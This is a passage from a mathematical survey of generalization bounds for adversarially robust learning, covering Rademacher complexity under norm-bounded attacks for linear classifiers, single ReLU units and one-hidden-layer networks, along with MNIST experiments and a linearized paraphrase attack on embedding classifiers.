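$$\frac{\Lambda(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)\sqrt d}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The $\sqrt d$ inside the parentheses is the length of the largest perturbation, as in the two-class theorem. The one outside comes from the grid, and Mustafa and colleagues note that it would shrink if the perturbations lay in a set of lower dimension.

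Since $K$ vectors of norm $M$ can have a combined Frobenius norm of $M\sqrt K$, this bound grows as $\sqrt K\sqrt d$, while Yin and colleagues' bound grows as $K\sqrt K$. It is therefore better when $K$ is well above $\sqrt d$. For MNIST, $\sqrt d$ is 28, so the bound doesn't help with ten digits, though it could help with thousands of classes. For deep networks, Xiao and colleagues later avoided a separate factor of $K$ by covering the multi-class loss directly, though $K$ can still enter through the architecture and the weight norms.

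### The experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested the theory by training ten-class linear classifiers on MNIST. They used only 1,000 training images, to make the generalization gap easy to see, and added an $\ell_1$ penalty $\lambda\|W\|_1$ on the weight matrix to the robust training loss. The attack on a linear classifier can be calculated directly, so they didn't need an iterative one. They trained ten times for each pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$, drawing a new sample of images each time. The robust gap fell as $\lambda$ increased.

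They then trained a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on the whole MNIST training set. Training and evaluation both used PGD. Again, a stronger $\ell_1$ penalty came with a smaller gap. This is the paper's only experiment on a nonlinear model, and the network is deeper than those their upper bounds cover.

Both results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence for $\ell_1$ penalties in particular. The experiments don't include an $\ell_2$ penalty for comparison, and almost any penalty will reduce the gap if it is strong enough. A penalty that sets all the weights to zero, for example, eliminates the gap but leaves a classifier no better than guessing. The plots show only the gap, so we can't tell from them whether robust test accuracy improved.

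Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, compared penalties for two-class linear classifiers on Gaussian data. They calculated the exact robust test error as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, tuning the strength of each penalty separately. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the $\ell_1$ penalty had a lower robust error than the $\ell_2$ penalty when $\varepsilon$ was large and data were scarce, because the attack turned fewer of its correct predictions into errors. With as many examples as dimensions, the best exponent for the penalty moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as $\varepsilon$ grew, so neither $\ell_1$ nor $\ell_2$ was best at intermediate radii. These results support the advice of Yin and colleagues for strong attacks, but not as a general rule.

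The last MNIST experiment varied the dimension. Yin and colleagues set $\lambda=0$ and compared the original 784-pixel images with versions of 196 and 3,136 pixels. To shrink an image, they replaced each 2 × 2 block of pixels with one pixel whose value is the square root of the block's sum of squares. To expand an image, they replaced each pixel of value $a$ with a 2 × 2 block of pixels of value $a/2$. Both operations preserve $\|x\|_2$. At the same $\varepsilon$, the robust gap grew with the dimension.

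Keeping $\|x\|_2$ fixed makes the comparison a natural test of the theorem, because the usual bound on the standard complexity is then the same for all three data sets at a given $\ell_2$ cap on the weights. The attack term is proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is 14, 28 and 56. The results go in the predicted direction, though with $\lambda=0$ nothing held the weight norms fixed.

But the control also makes the attack stronger relative to the image, because it replaces each pixel of value $a$ with four copies of value $a/2$ while $\varepsilon$ stays the same. If a linear classifier gives each copy the weight $c$, together they contribute $4c\cdot a/2=2ca$ to the score, and the attacker can change the score by up to $4|c|\varepsilon$. A weight of $2c$ on the original pixel also contributes $2ca$, and an attacker with radius $2\varepsilon$ can change that by the same amount. Unequal weights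 never help, since averaging them leaves the score unchanged and cannot increase the $\ell_1$ norm. For a linear classifier, going from 784 to 3,136 pixels in this experiment is therefore equivalent to keeping the original images and doubling the attack radius.

If the four copies had kept the full value $a$, they would contribute $4ca$ to the score, and the attacker could again change it by up to $4|c|\varepsilon$. A weight of $4c$ on the original pixel gives the same contribution and the same maximum change at the original radius. The dimension would therefore be four times larger, but linear classifiers could produce the same set of robust losses. The experiment confirms that the gap grows when pixels shrink relative to $\varepsilon$, but it is not evidence that images with more pixels are harder to classify robustly.

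## Other attack norms and the choice of weight norm

An $\ell_2$ attack bounds the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and an $\ell_1$ attack bounds the sum of the absolute changes, so an $\ell_1$ attacker may put the entire change into one pixel. Awasthi and colleagues extended the linear theorem to every pairing of an $\ell_r$ attack with an $\ell_p$ cap on the weights. Whether the attack term grows with the dimension depends only on how $r$ compares with $p$.

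### The theorem

Let $r^*$ be the dual exponent of $r$, so that $1/r+1/r^*=1$. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of $\langle w,\delta\rangle$ over perturbations with $\|\delta\|_r\le\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$. Hence

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}.$$

For $r=\infty$, this is the $\|w\|_1$ formula from the previous section. An $\ell_2$ attacker moves the input along $w$ in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An $\ell_1$ attacker changes only the pixel with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$.

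For weights with $\|w\|_p\le M$, the theorem states that

$$\max\left\{\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\;\frac{\varepsilon MD}{2\sqrt{2n}}\right\}\le\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon MD}{2\sqrt n},\qquad D=\max\left(d^{\,1-\frac1r-\frac1p},\,1\right).$$

The proof for $\ell_\infty$ attacks carries over with $\|w\|_{r^*}$ in place of $\|w\|_1$, because it needs only that $w$ and $-w$ have the same norm and both belong to the class. Only the step for $v<0$ changes slightly. Let $w_0$ be the vector in the class with the largest $\ell_{r^*}$ norm, and choose whichever of $w_0$ and $-w_0$ has a nonnegative inner product with $u$. This gives $S(u,v)\ge|v|\,\|w_0\|_{r^*}$. The attack term in the upper bound is therefore $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt n)$ times the largest $\ell_{r^*}$ norm in the class, and the one in the lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

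It remains to show that this largest norm is $MD$. If $p\ge r^*$, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\|w\|_{r^*}\le d^{\,\frac1{r^*}-\frac1p}\,\|w\|_p,$$

and since $1/r^*=1-1/r$, this is the exponent in the theorem. The vector whose weights all equal $Md^{-1/p}$ attains the bound. If $p\le r^*$, scale $w$ so that $\|w\|_p=1$. No weight then exceeds 1 in size, so raising the exponent from $p$ to $r^*$ can only shrink each term of the sum, and $\|w\|_{r^*}\le1$. A vector with a single nonzero weight attains this bound.

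The paper's appendix restates the theorem without the maximum with 1. This makes the upper bound too small whenever $p<r^*$, so the version in the main text is the one to use.

The first three rows of the table below give $D$. The last row shows how the standard complexity grows with $d$ when the inputs are dense, with entries of fixed typical size.

| | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
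| $\ell_1$ attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 1 | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |
| No attack, dense inputs | at most $\sqrt{\log d}$ | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |

### The rule for choosing a regularizer

The factor $D$ equals 1 exactly when $1/r+1/p\ge1$, that is, when $p\le r^*$. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend regularizing with an $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ between 1 and $r^*$. This range contains only $p=1$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, any $p$ from 1 to 2 under $\ell_2$ attacks, and every $p$ under $\ell_1$ attacks.

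Of the exponents that qualify, $p=r^*$ excludes the fewest classifiers at a given $M$, because $\ell_p$ balls grow with $p$. It also bounds $\|w\|_{r^*}$, which determines how far the attacker can lower the margin. For an attack in an arbitrary norm, Awasthi and colleagues suggest regularizing with the dual norm and leave this to future work. The argument above already covers this case, since the theorem holds with $D=1$ if the dual norm of $w$ is at most $M$.

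The rule compares classes with the same $M$, which, as with the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ caps earlier, is not always a fair comparison. Nor does it determine how much the attack adds relative to the standard complexity. For dense inputs with entries of typical size $s$, the standard complexity is of order $Msd^{1/q}/\sqrt n$ when $p>1$. Dividing the attack term by this gives, for $p\ge r^*$, a ratio of order

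$$\frac{\varepsilon}{s\,d^{1/r}}.$$

The denominator is the length of the input in the attacker's own norm, and $p$ has dropped out.

For images with 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, and $s=0.5$, an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5 adds 0.9% to the standard bound under an $\ell_2$ cap, where $D=1$. An $\ell_\infty$ cap breaks the rule and gives $D=55$, but the attack still adds 0.9% because the standard bound is also 55 times larger. Breaking the rule does matter for sparse inputs, as it did under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

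### Dimension in the standard complexity

Following the rule removes $d$ from the attack term but not from the rest of the bound. With $u=\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ as before, the standard complexity is $\frac Mn\mathbb E\|u\|_q$. For $p=1$ the dual exponent is $q=\infty$, so the norm is the largest of the $d$ values $|u_j|$. Each $u_j$ measures how well one feature matches the random signs, and with more features there is a better chance that one of them matches well by luck. Counting each feature with both signs gives a list of $2d$ functions, and the bound for finite lists then gives

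$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)\le\frac{M\sqrt{2\log(2d)}}{\sqrt n}\,\max_j\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nx_{ij}^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2\log(2d)}$ is 3.8 for 784 pixels and 4.5 for 10,000 features. The complexity grows this way when the features are roughly independent, but adding copies of an existing feature does not change it. For $d=784$, $M=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and pixel values of at most 1, the term that does not depend on the attack is at most 0.038, while the attack term for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is only 0.0005.

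Awasthi and colleagues also tightened the standard bounds for other values of $p$. For $1<p\le2$, the usual bound was

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)\le\frac Mn\sqrt{q-1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|_q^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Theirs is

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)\le\frac Mn\,c_q\left(\sum_{j=1}^d\Big(\sum_{i=1}^nx_{ij}^2\Big)^{q/2}\right)^{1/q},\qquad c_q=\sqrt2\left(\frac{\Gamma\big(\frac{q+1}2\big)}{\sqrt\pi}\right)^{1/q},$$

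and it also holds for $p>2$ with $c_q=1$. The proof moves the expectation inside the $q$-th root by Jensen's inequality. It then applies Khintchine's inequality to each $u_j$, a weighted sum of random signs. For $q\ge2$, the $q$-th moment of such a sum is at most that of a Gaussian variable with the same variance, which is where $c_q$ comes from.

The older bound combines the lengths of the individual examples, while the newer one combines the sizes of the individual features, each measured across the whole sample. For $q\ge2$ the newer quantity is never larger, and it can be smaller by a factor of up to $\min(n,d)^{1/2-1/q}$. The constant also improves, by a factor that approaches $\sqrt e\approx1.65$ as $q$ grows. The two bounds coincide at $p=2$, and only the constant changes if all the entries have the same size.

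The newer bound improves most on the older one when the data are sparse. In the earlier example, each document contains about 100 of 10,000 possible words, each with size $s$. Suppose that each word appears in 1% of the documents. For $p=4/3$, so that $q=4$, the older bound is $5.5Ms/\sqrt n$ and the newer one is $1.3Ms/\sqrt n$. For $p=1$, the older bound uses the largest entry in the data instead of the root-mean-square size of a feature, and gives $4.5Ms/\sqrt n$, while the formula above gives $0.45Ms/\sqrt n$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon=s/10$ adds $0.05Ms/\sqrt n$ to both $p=1$ bounds. This is about 1% of the older bound and 11% of the newer one, so a loose standard bound can make an attack look harmless.

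### Two caps at once

The two-cap bound of Khim and Loh also covers general $\ell_r$ attacks. The cap $\|w\|_{r^*}\le M_{r^*}$ replaces the $\ell_1$ cap, and the attack term becomes $\varepsilon M_{r^*}/(2\sqrt n)$. This improves on using only an $\ell_2$ cap of $M_2$ when the classifiers of interest have an $\ell_{r^*}$ norm well below $M_2D$, the largest that the $\ell_2$ cap allows. The pairing argument gives the missing lower bound, since the class with both caps still contains $-w$ whenever it contains $w$. The attack term is therefore tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$ if some classifier in the class reaches the cap $M_{r^*}$.

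Their classifiers also have an intercept $b$, but the bound has no term for it. Leaving it out is correct only if $b$ is the same for the whole class. If $b$ can take any value between $-b_0$ and $b_0$, it adds at most $b_0/\sqrt n$ to the Rademacher complexity.

For the hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)$, Khim and Loh separate two effects of the attack on the robust risk. The attack adds complexity, which contributes $\varepsilon M_{r^*}/\sqrt n$ after the usual doubling, and it raises the training loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$ times the fraction of training examples whose worst-case margin is below 1. Only the complexity term shrinks with more data. The robust risk can therefore still be large if many training examples have small worst-case margins, even under their conclusion that attacks have limited effects on generalization.

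### Attacks whose shape depends on the input

The attacks so far allow the same perturbations at every input. Paraphrasing attacks on text do not, since some sentences have many more harmless-looking rewordings than others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study a linear classifier applied to $z(x)$, the embedding vector that a language model computes from a text $x$. A paraphrase counts as keeping the meaning if its embedding under a second model, the proxy, is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. The attacker must find such a paraphrase that also pushes the classifier's score across the boundary.

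Text is discrete, so they approximate the paraphrases near $x$ by a vector $t$ of $k$ continuous coordinates. To first order, $t$ moves the target embedding by $J(x)t$ and the proxy embedding by $P(x)t$, where $J$ and $P$ are matrices of derivatives. With $G=P^\top P$, the attacker's constraint is $t^\top Gt\le\varepsilon^2$, an ellipsoid. They assume that $G$ is invertible, since otherwise the attacker could move the target embedding in some direction without the proxy registering any change. Writing $t=G^{-1/2}a$ turns the constraint into $\|a\|_2\le\varepsilon$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

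$$\max_{t^\top Gt\le\varepsilon^2}w^\top Jt=\varepsilon\,\|G^{-1/2}J^\top w\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{w^\top S(x)w},\qquad S(x)=JG^{-1}J^\top.$$

The worst-case margin is therefore $y(\langle w,z(x)\rangle+b)-\varepsilon\sqrt{w^\top S(x)w}$. If $S(x)$ is the identity for every input, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ and the attack is an ordinary $\ell_2$ attack on the embedding.

The earlier proof relied on every example having the same penalty, so that the attack contributed one random sum, $\varepsilon\sum_i\sigma_i$, times one norm of $w$. Now the contribution is $\varepsilon\sum_i\sigma_i\sqrt{w^\top S(x_i)w}$, which doesn't factor. For $\|w\|_2\le M$, $|b|\le b_0$ and positive semidefinite $S(x)$, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that on every sample the complexity of the worst-case margins is at most

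$$C\left\{\frac{\sqrt{M^2+b_0^2}}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\|z(x_i)\|_2^2+1\big)\Big)^{1/2}+\varepsilon M\sqrt{\frac{\bar T}{n}}\right\},\qquad\bar T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{tr}\,S(x_i),$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. Dividing this by $\gamma$ gives, up to a constant, the complexity term in a margin bound on the robust error. If $\|z(x)\|_2$ and the trace of $S(x)$ are bounded, the rate is again $1/\sqrt n$, with no explicit dependence on the dimension of the embedding.

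The trace can be derived from Andreas Maurer's vector-contraction inequality, a version of Talagrand's lemma for functions with several outputs. The penalty is the Euclidean length of the vector $S(x_i)^{1/2}w$, and length is a 1-Lipschitz function. The inequality replaces the penalty with a sum in which every coordinate of the vector has its own random sign, and multiplies the bound by $\sqrt2$. That sum is linear in $w$, and its supremum has expectation at most $M\sqrt{\sum_i\mathrm{tr}\,S(x_i)}$.

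When the ellipsoid is the same for all inputs, the bound with the trace is looser than necessary, because the general argument for norms gives an attack term of at most $\varepsilon M\sqrt\Lambda/(2\sqrt n)$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$. With $k$ paraphrase coordinates, the trace is at most $k\Lambda$, so allowing the shape to vary increases this bound by at most a factor of order $\sqrt k$.

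When the attack's shape varies between examples, bounding the largest eigenvalue is not enough to make the complexity shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows. Consider an embedding with $2^n$ coordinates, one for each pattern of $n$ signs, and let $S(x_i)$ be diagonal, with a 1 wherever the $i$-th sign of the pattern is positive and a 0 elsewhere. Every $S(x_i)$ has largest eigenvalue 1. A weight vector of norm $M$ with a single nonzero coordinate has a penalty of $\varepsilon M$ on the examples where that coordinate's pattern is positive and 0 on the rest, so the class can produce every pattern of these two penalties. If all the embeddings are zero, the complexity is at least $\varepsilon M/2$ for every $n$.

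The theorem applies to a linear classifier trained on fixed embedding models, and to the linearized attack rather than to real paraphrases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the linearization on FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, but did not evaluate the complexity bound. At the largest budgets, the linear model predicted that about 97% of 185 sentences could be flipped, while a search through up to 40 generated paraphrases per sentence succeeded for about 39%. The gap is partly because the search covered few of the possible paraphrases. The linear model also underestimated the budget that a successful paraphrase needed, though it ranked sentences by vulnerability fairly well (rank correlation 0.58).

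## One hidden layer and the problem of the inner maximization

The results for linear classifiers rest on an exact formula for the worst-case margin. A network with even one hidden layer has no such formula in general, and the standard proofs for networks without an attacker break down too. Consider networks with $h$ hidden neurons and one output,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^hu_j\,\rho(\langle w_j,x\rangle),\qquad\|u\|_1\le\Lambda,\quad\|w_j\|_p\le M,$$

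where the activation $\rho$ is $L_\rho$-Lipschitz and $\rho(0)=0$.

### Why layer-by-layer proofs fail

Without an attacker, peeling removes the output layer in one step. For fixed signs and hidden weights, the sum inside the Rademacher complexity is linear in $u$, so

$$\sup_{\|u\|_1\le\Lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\sum_{j=1}^hu_j\,\rho(\langle w_j,x_i\rangle)=\Lambda\max_j\left|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\rho(\langle w_j,x_i\rangle)\right|.$$

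The network that attains the supremum puts all its output weight on a single neuron. The contraction lemma then removes the activation $\rho$ and leaves a linear class. For $p=2$ and inputs of length at most $B$, the resulting bound is $2L_\rho\Lambda MB/\sqrt n$, which has no factor for the width or the dimension.

A network with two hidden neurons shows what goes wrong under attack. The neurons compute $(x_1+x_2)_+$ and $(x_1-x_2)_+$, where $(z)_+=\max(z,0)$ is the ReLU activation. The input is $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and the attack is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon=0.25$. Only the output weights change between rows of the table below.

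| Output weights | Worst-case input | Hidden outputs there | Network output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0.75,-0.25)$ | $(0.5,1)$ | 0.5 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0.75,0.25)$ | $(1,0.5)$ | 0.5 |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | $(0.75,0)$, among others | $(0.75,0.75)$ | 0.75 |

Either neuron alone gives a worst-case output of 0.5, but their average gives 0.75, because a change in $x_2$ that lowers one neuron raises the other. If this example has a positive random sign, the best network uses both neurons, so the peeling step above fails. The worst-case output is a minimum of linear functions of $u$, so it is concave in $u$ but not linear.

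Layer-by-layer covering fails on the same example. The proof of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky fixes the first layer, computes its outputs on the training sample, and covers the set of outputs the second layer can produce from them. Without an attacker, the hidden outputs in this example are $(1,1)$ for any second layer. Under attack, they depend on the second layer's weights, which are not yet fixed at that step of the proof.

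Xiao and colleagues describe the same obstacle for networks of any depth. The worst-case input for the first $L-1$ layers generally differs from the worst-case input for all $L$, so a recursion from one depth to the next compares complexities on two different samples. Replacing the robust loss with a surrogate that has no inner maximization avoids this problem. Awasthi and colleagues instead kept the robust loss and looked for networks simple enough to analyze directly.

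### A single ReLU unit

For a single unit $f(x)=(\langle w,x\rangle)_+$, the attacker's problem still has an exact solution. ReLU never decreases, so the attacker lowers $\langle w,x\rangle$ as far as possible when $y=+1$ and raises it as far as possible when $y=-1$. Both cases fit in one formula:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}y\,(\langle w,x'\rangle)_+=y\,\big(\langle w,x\rangle-y\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}\big)_+.$$

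Near the origin, the effect of the attack depends on the label. If $y=+1$ and $\|x\|_r\le\varepsilon$, the attacker can move the input to the origin, where every unit outputs 0. Such an example has the same worst-case margin for every $w$, so it can't help the class fit random signs. If $y=-1$, the attacker maximizes the output instead, and the largest output it can reach depends on $w$.

Let $T$ be the set of training examples that have $y_i=-1$ or $\|x_i\|_r>\varepsilon$. Contraction removes the ReLU from these examples, and the linear theorem gives

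$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal G})\le\frac{|T|}n\,\mathfrak R_T(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon MD}{2\sqrt n},$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal G}$ is the class of worst-case margins of the unit, $\mathcal F$ is the linear class with $\|w\|_p\le M$, and $D=\max(d^{1-1/r-1/p},1)$ as before. The published theorem omits the factor $|T|/n$, although it appears in the proof. Without it, dropping examples from $T$ would usually raise the bound, since $\mathfrak R_T$ averages over fewer of them.

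The distinction hardly matters for images. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, an image falls outside $T$ only if no pixel is brighter than $\varepsilon$, which means the image is almost black. So for ordinary photographs, $T$ is the whole sample, and the bound is the same as for a linear classifier.

The lower bound comes from fixing a direction $s$ with $\|s\|_p=1$ and choosing only the length of $w=bs$, with $0\le b\le M$. If the signed sum for that direction is positive, the best length is $M$, and otherwise it is 0. The expected positive part of a symmetric sum is half its expected absolute value, and Khintchine's inequality bounds that from below. Taking the best direction gives

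$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal G})\ge\frac M{2\sqrt2\,n}\sup_{\|s\|_p=1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\langle s,x_i\rangle-y_i\varepsilon\|s\|_{r^*}\big)_+^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Awasthi and colleagues use this to ask when the dimension factor $D$ is unavoidable. Let $s$ be the direction with the largest $\ell_{r^*}$ norm, and suppose that for $m$ of the examples the term in parentheses is at least $\kappa\varepsilon\|s\|_{r^*}$. The complexity is then at least $\kappa\varepsilon MD\sqrt m/(2\sqrt2\,n)$. The paper has $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, which cannot be right because with $m=n$ the lower bound would not shrink with more data and would eventually exceed the upper bound.

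The results leave open how close the two bounds are, and two simple cases show that it depends on the data. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, images whose pixels are all near 0.5 give a lower bound of about $0.18M\sqrt d/\sqrt n$ and an upper bound of about $0.52M\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. Nearly all of each bound comes from the images rather than the attack. But for $n$ mutually orthogonal inputs of length $B$ and no attack, the lower bound is only $MB/(2\sqrt2\,n)$, while the complexity, calculated directly, is about $MB/\sqrt{2n}$. The lower bound is then too small by a factor of order $\sqrt n$, because it uses a single direction fixed before the random signs are drawn.

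A single ReLU unit is also a poor classifier. Its output is never negative, so its margin on an example with $y=-1$ is never positive, and every such example counts as an error in the margin bound. The result matters mainly as a step towards networks with several units.

### Covering all the weights at once

For a full hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues avoid the recursion by covering the weights of both layers together. Let $B$ now be the largest $\ell_r$ norm of a training input. Hölder's inequality shows that no network in the class can output more than

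$$A=L_\rho\Lambda MD(B+\varepsilon)$$

in absolute value on any attacked input. The proof covers the set of output weights to within $\Lambda/(2\sqrt n)$ in $\ell_1$ norm, and the set of weights for each neuron to within $M/(2\sqrt n)$ in $\ell_p$ norm.

The next step compares a network $f$ with its neighbor $g$ in the cover. They may have different worst-case inputs, so the proof evaluates both at the same one. If $x_g$ is the worst-case input for $g$, then

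$$\min_{x'}yf(x')-\min_{x'}yg(x')\le yf(x_g)-yg(x_g),$$

because the minimum for $f$ cannot exceed its value at $x_g$. Exchanging the roles of $f$ and $g$ handles the other direction. The difference between the two worst-case margins is therefore at most the difference between two ordinary outputs at one input inside the perturbation set, and the chosen radii make this at most $A/\sqrt n$. Nobody needs to know where the worst-case inputs are, and Xiao and colleagues later built their proof for deep networks on the same comparison.

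It remains to count the cover. A ball of radius $R$ in $k$ dimensions has a cover of radius $\zeta$ with at most $(3R/\zeta)^k$ points. Each neuron has $d$ weights and needs at most $(6\sqrt n)^d$ points, and the $h$ output weights need $(6\sqrt n)^h$. The whole cover has at most $(6\sqrt n)^{h(d+1)}$ networks, and the bound for finite lists gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac A{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{h(d+1)\log(36n)}\right).$$

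The paper's bound has $d(h+1)$ in place of $h(d+1)$ because its cover treats $u$ as if it had $d$ entries. The logarithm is $\log36$ in the main text and $\log(9n)$ in the appendix, but the last line of the proof gives $\log(36n)$.

The factor of roughly $\sqrt{dh}$, the square root of the number of weights, arises because the cover approximates every weight separately, even when changing the weights barely affects the outputs on the sample. The norm caps set the size of each ball but don't reduce the number of coordinates. Choosing $p\le r^*$, the rule from the linear case, makes $D=1$ but doesn't remove this factor.

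For MNIST images with $d=784$, $h=100$ and $n=60{,}000$, the bound is about $4.4A$. No output exceeds $A$, so the complexity can't either, and the bound is uninformative whatever the norm caps are. It drops below $A$ only at about 1.4 million examples.

Xiao and colleagues apply their deep-network bound to this case and remove the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ by using Dudley's integral instead of a single radius. Their bound caps the Frobenius norms of the two layers. For ReLU units and $p=2$, this describes the same networks as the older bound when the products of the caps agree, because multiplying $w_j$ by a positive constant and dividing $u_j$ by it leaves the function unchanged. The two bounds can therefore be compared directly. The new bound has a constant of $24\sqrt{\log6}\approx32$, while the corresponding factor in the older bound is $\sqrt{\log(36n)}\approx3.8$ for 60,000 examples, which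 makes the older bound about eight times smaller. Xiao and colleagues call their bound strictly tighter, but it is smaller only when $\log(36n)$ exceeds about 1,030, which no data set will reach.

### The geometry of the worst-case perturbation

Awasthi and colleagues' second approach uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron's input changes sign. They first show that some worst-case perturbation has the full length $\varepsilon$ if $\|x\|_r\ge\varepsilon$ or if the network has fewer neurons than input dimensions.

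If the minimum lies strictly inside the perturbation set and no neuron's pre-activation is zero there, the network is linear nearby. It must also be constant nearby, because a nonconstant linear function has no interior minimum. We can then move the input without changing the output until it reaches the boundary or a point where some pre-activation becomes zero. In the second case, we hold that pre-activation at zero and repeat the argument in one dimension fewer. The process ends at the boundary or at a point where $d$ neurons with linearly independent weights all have zero pre-activation. Only the origin satisfies this, and it lies strictly inside the perturbation set only if $\|x\|_r<\varepsilon$.

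The argument works only if the neurons have no intercepts. With intercepts, the one-dimensional network $(x-1)_++(1-x)_+$ has its minimum at $x=1$, so the best perturbation of that input is zero.

For $\ell_2$ attacks, the signs of the neurons determine the perturbation explicitly. At the worst-case input, let $P$, $Z$ and $N$ be the sets of neurons whose value before the ReLU is positive, zero and negative. Write $\Pi_Z$ for the projection onto the span of the weight vectors in $Z$. For $y=+1$, let $g$ be the part of $\sum_{j\in P}u_jw_j$ orthogonal to that span. If $\|x\|_2\ge\varepsilon$ and $g\ne0$, the worst-case perturbation is

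$$\delta=-\Pi_Zx-\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-\|\Pi_Zx\|_2^2}\;\frac g{\|g\|_2}.$$

The first term brings the neurons in $Z$ to zero, and the second uses the rest of the budget to lower the positive part of the network. For $y=-1$, $-u$ replaces $u$.

Suppose a network has two neurons with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and output weights of 1, and the attacker perturbs the input $(0.1,10)$ with $\varepsilon=1$. Lowering $x_1$ below zero doesn't reduce the output any further, so the attacker moves it exactly to zero and uses the rest of the perturbation to lower $x_2$. The worst-case input is about $(0,9.005)$, and the first neuron is in $Z$.

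The formula doesn't identify the three sets, and $h$ neurons can be divided among them in up to $3^h$ ways. Awasthi and colleagues note that even checking whether a given model is robust at one input is NP-hard. To bound the complexity, however, we only need to count the divisions that occur on the sample.

### A bound from sign patterns

Fix the weights and group the training examples by their pattern $(P,Z,N)$. Let $\Pi^*$ be the largest number of groups that any network in the class produces, and let $C^*$ be the number of different ways in which the class can divide the sample into groups. For $p=r=2$, the theorem states that

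$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{\Lambda M(B+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\,C^*\sqrt{\Pi^*}.$$

It assumes ReLU activations and $\|x_i\|_2\ge\varepsilon$ for every training input. A more general version covers attack norms with $1<r<\infty$, but not the $\ell_\infty$ attacks commonly used on images.

Within a group the network is linear, so a group of $m$ examples contributes at most about $\Lambda M(B+\varepsilon)\sqrt m$ to the signed sum. The total is largest when the groups have equal size, which gives the factor $\sqrt{\Pi^*}$. The weights that maximize the signed sum depend on the signs and may produce any of the $C^*$ groupings. The proof bounds the maximum over groupings by the sum over groupings, which adds the factor $C^*$.

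The proof also gives every example in a group the same perturbation, up to a sign that depends on the label. This follows from the formula for $\delta$ when $Z$ is empty. Otherwise $\delta$ contains $\Pi_Zx$, which varies within the group, so the published proof does not cover networks with neurons at zero.

The bound for $p=r=2$ does not contain the dimension or the width explicitly, but it can depend on both through $C^*$ and $\Pi^*$. Awasthi and colleagues do not bound $C^*$, which can be large even for one neuron in the plane. If the inputs are spread around a circle of radius greater than $\varepsilon$, each one switches from inactive to active at its own angle as the weight vector rotates, so $C^*$ is of order $n$. This bound then grows like $\sqrt n$, although the bound for a single ReLU unit shows that the true complexity shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

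A better argument could reduce this loss. When $Z$ is empty, the signed sum for each grouping concentrates around its mean, so $\sqrt{\Pi^*}+\sqrt{2\log C^*}$ can replace $C^*\sqrt{\Pi^*}$. But even without an attacker, $\log C^*$ can grow like $dh\log n$, which would bring back the factor of $\sqrt{dh\log n}$ from the covering proof.

### ε-adversarial shattering

Awasthi and colleagues introduce a new kind of shattering to control $\Pi^*$. In ordinary learning theory, a class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Here the roles are reversed, and each training input labels the weight vectors according to which neurons are active at its worst-case perturbation. The sample $\varepsilon$-adversarially shatters $w_1,\dots,w_t$ if every subset of these neurons is the active set for some training input. The similarly named robust shattering dimension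 in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) concerns classifiers labeling inputs and gives a lower bound on the data needed for robust learning.

Without an attacker, $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions can produce a number of patterns on $h$ neurons that grows like $h^d$. The hope is that the attack reduces the exponent. An active neuron must stay positive after the attacker has pushed it down, so its value at the original input needs some margin, and in classical theory a margin requirement can limit shattering independently of the dimension. If $Z$ is always empty and the sample shatters no set of more than $t$ neurons, a version of Sauer's lemma gives

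$$\Pi^*\le\sum_{i=0}^t\binom hi,$$

which is polynomial in $h$ for fixed $t$. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that under certain assumptions $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

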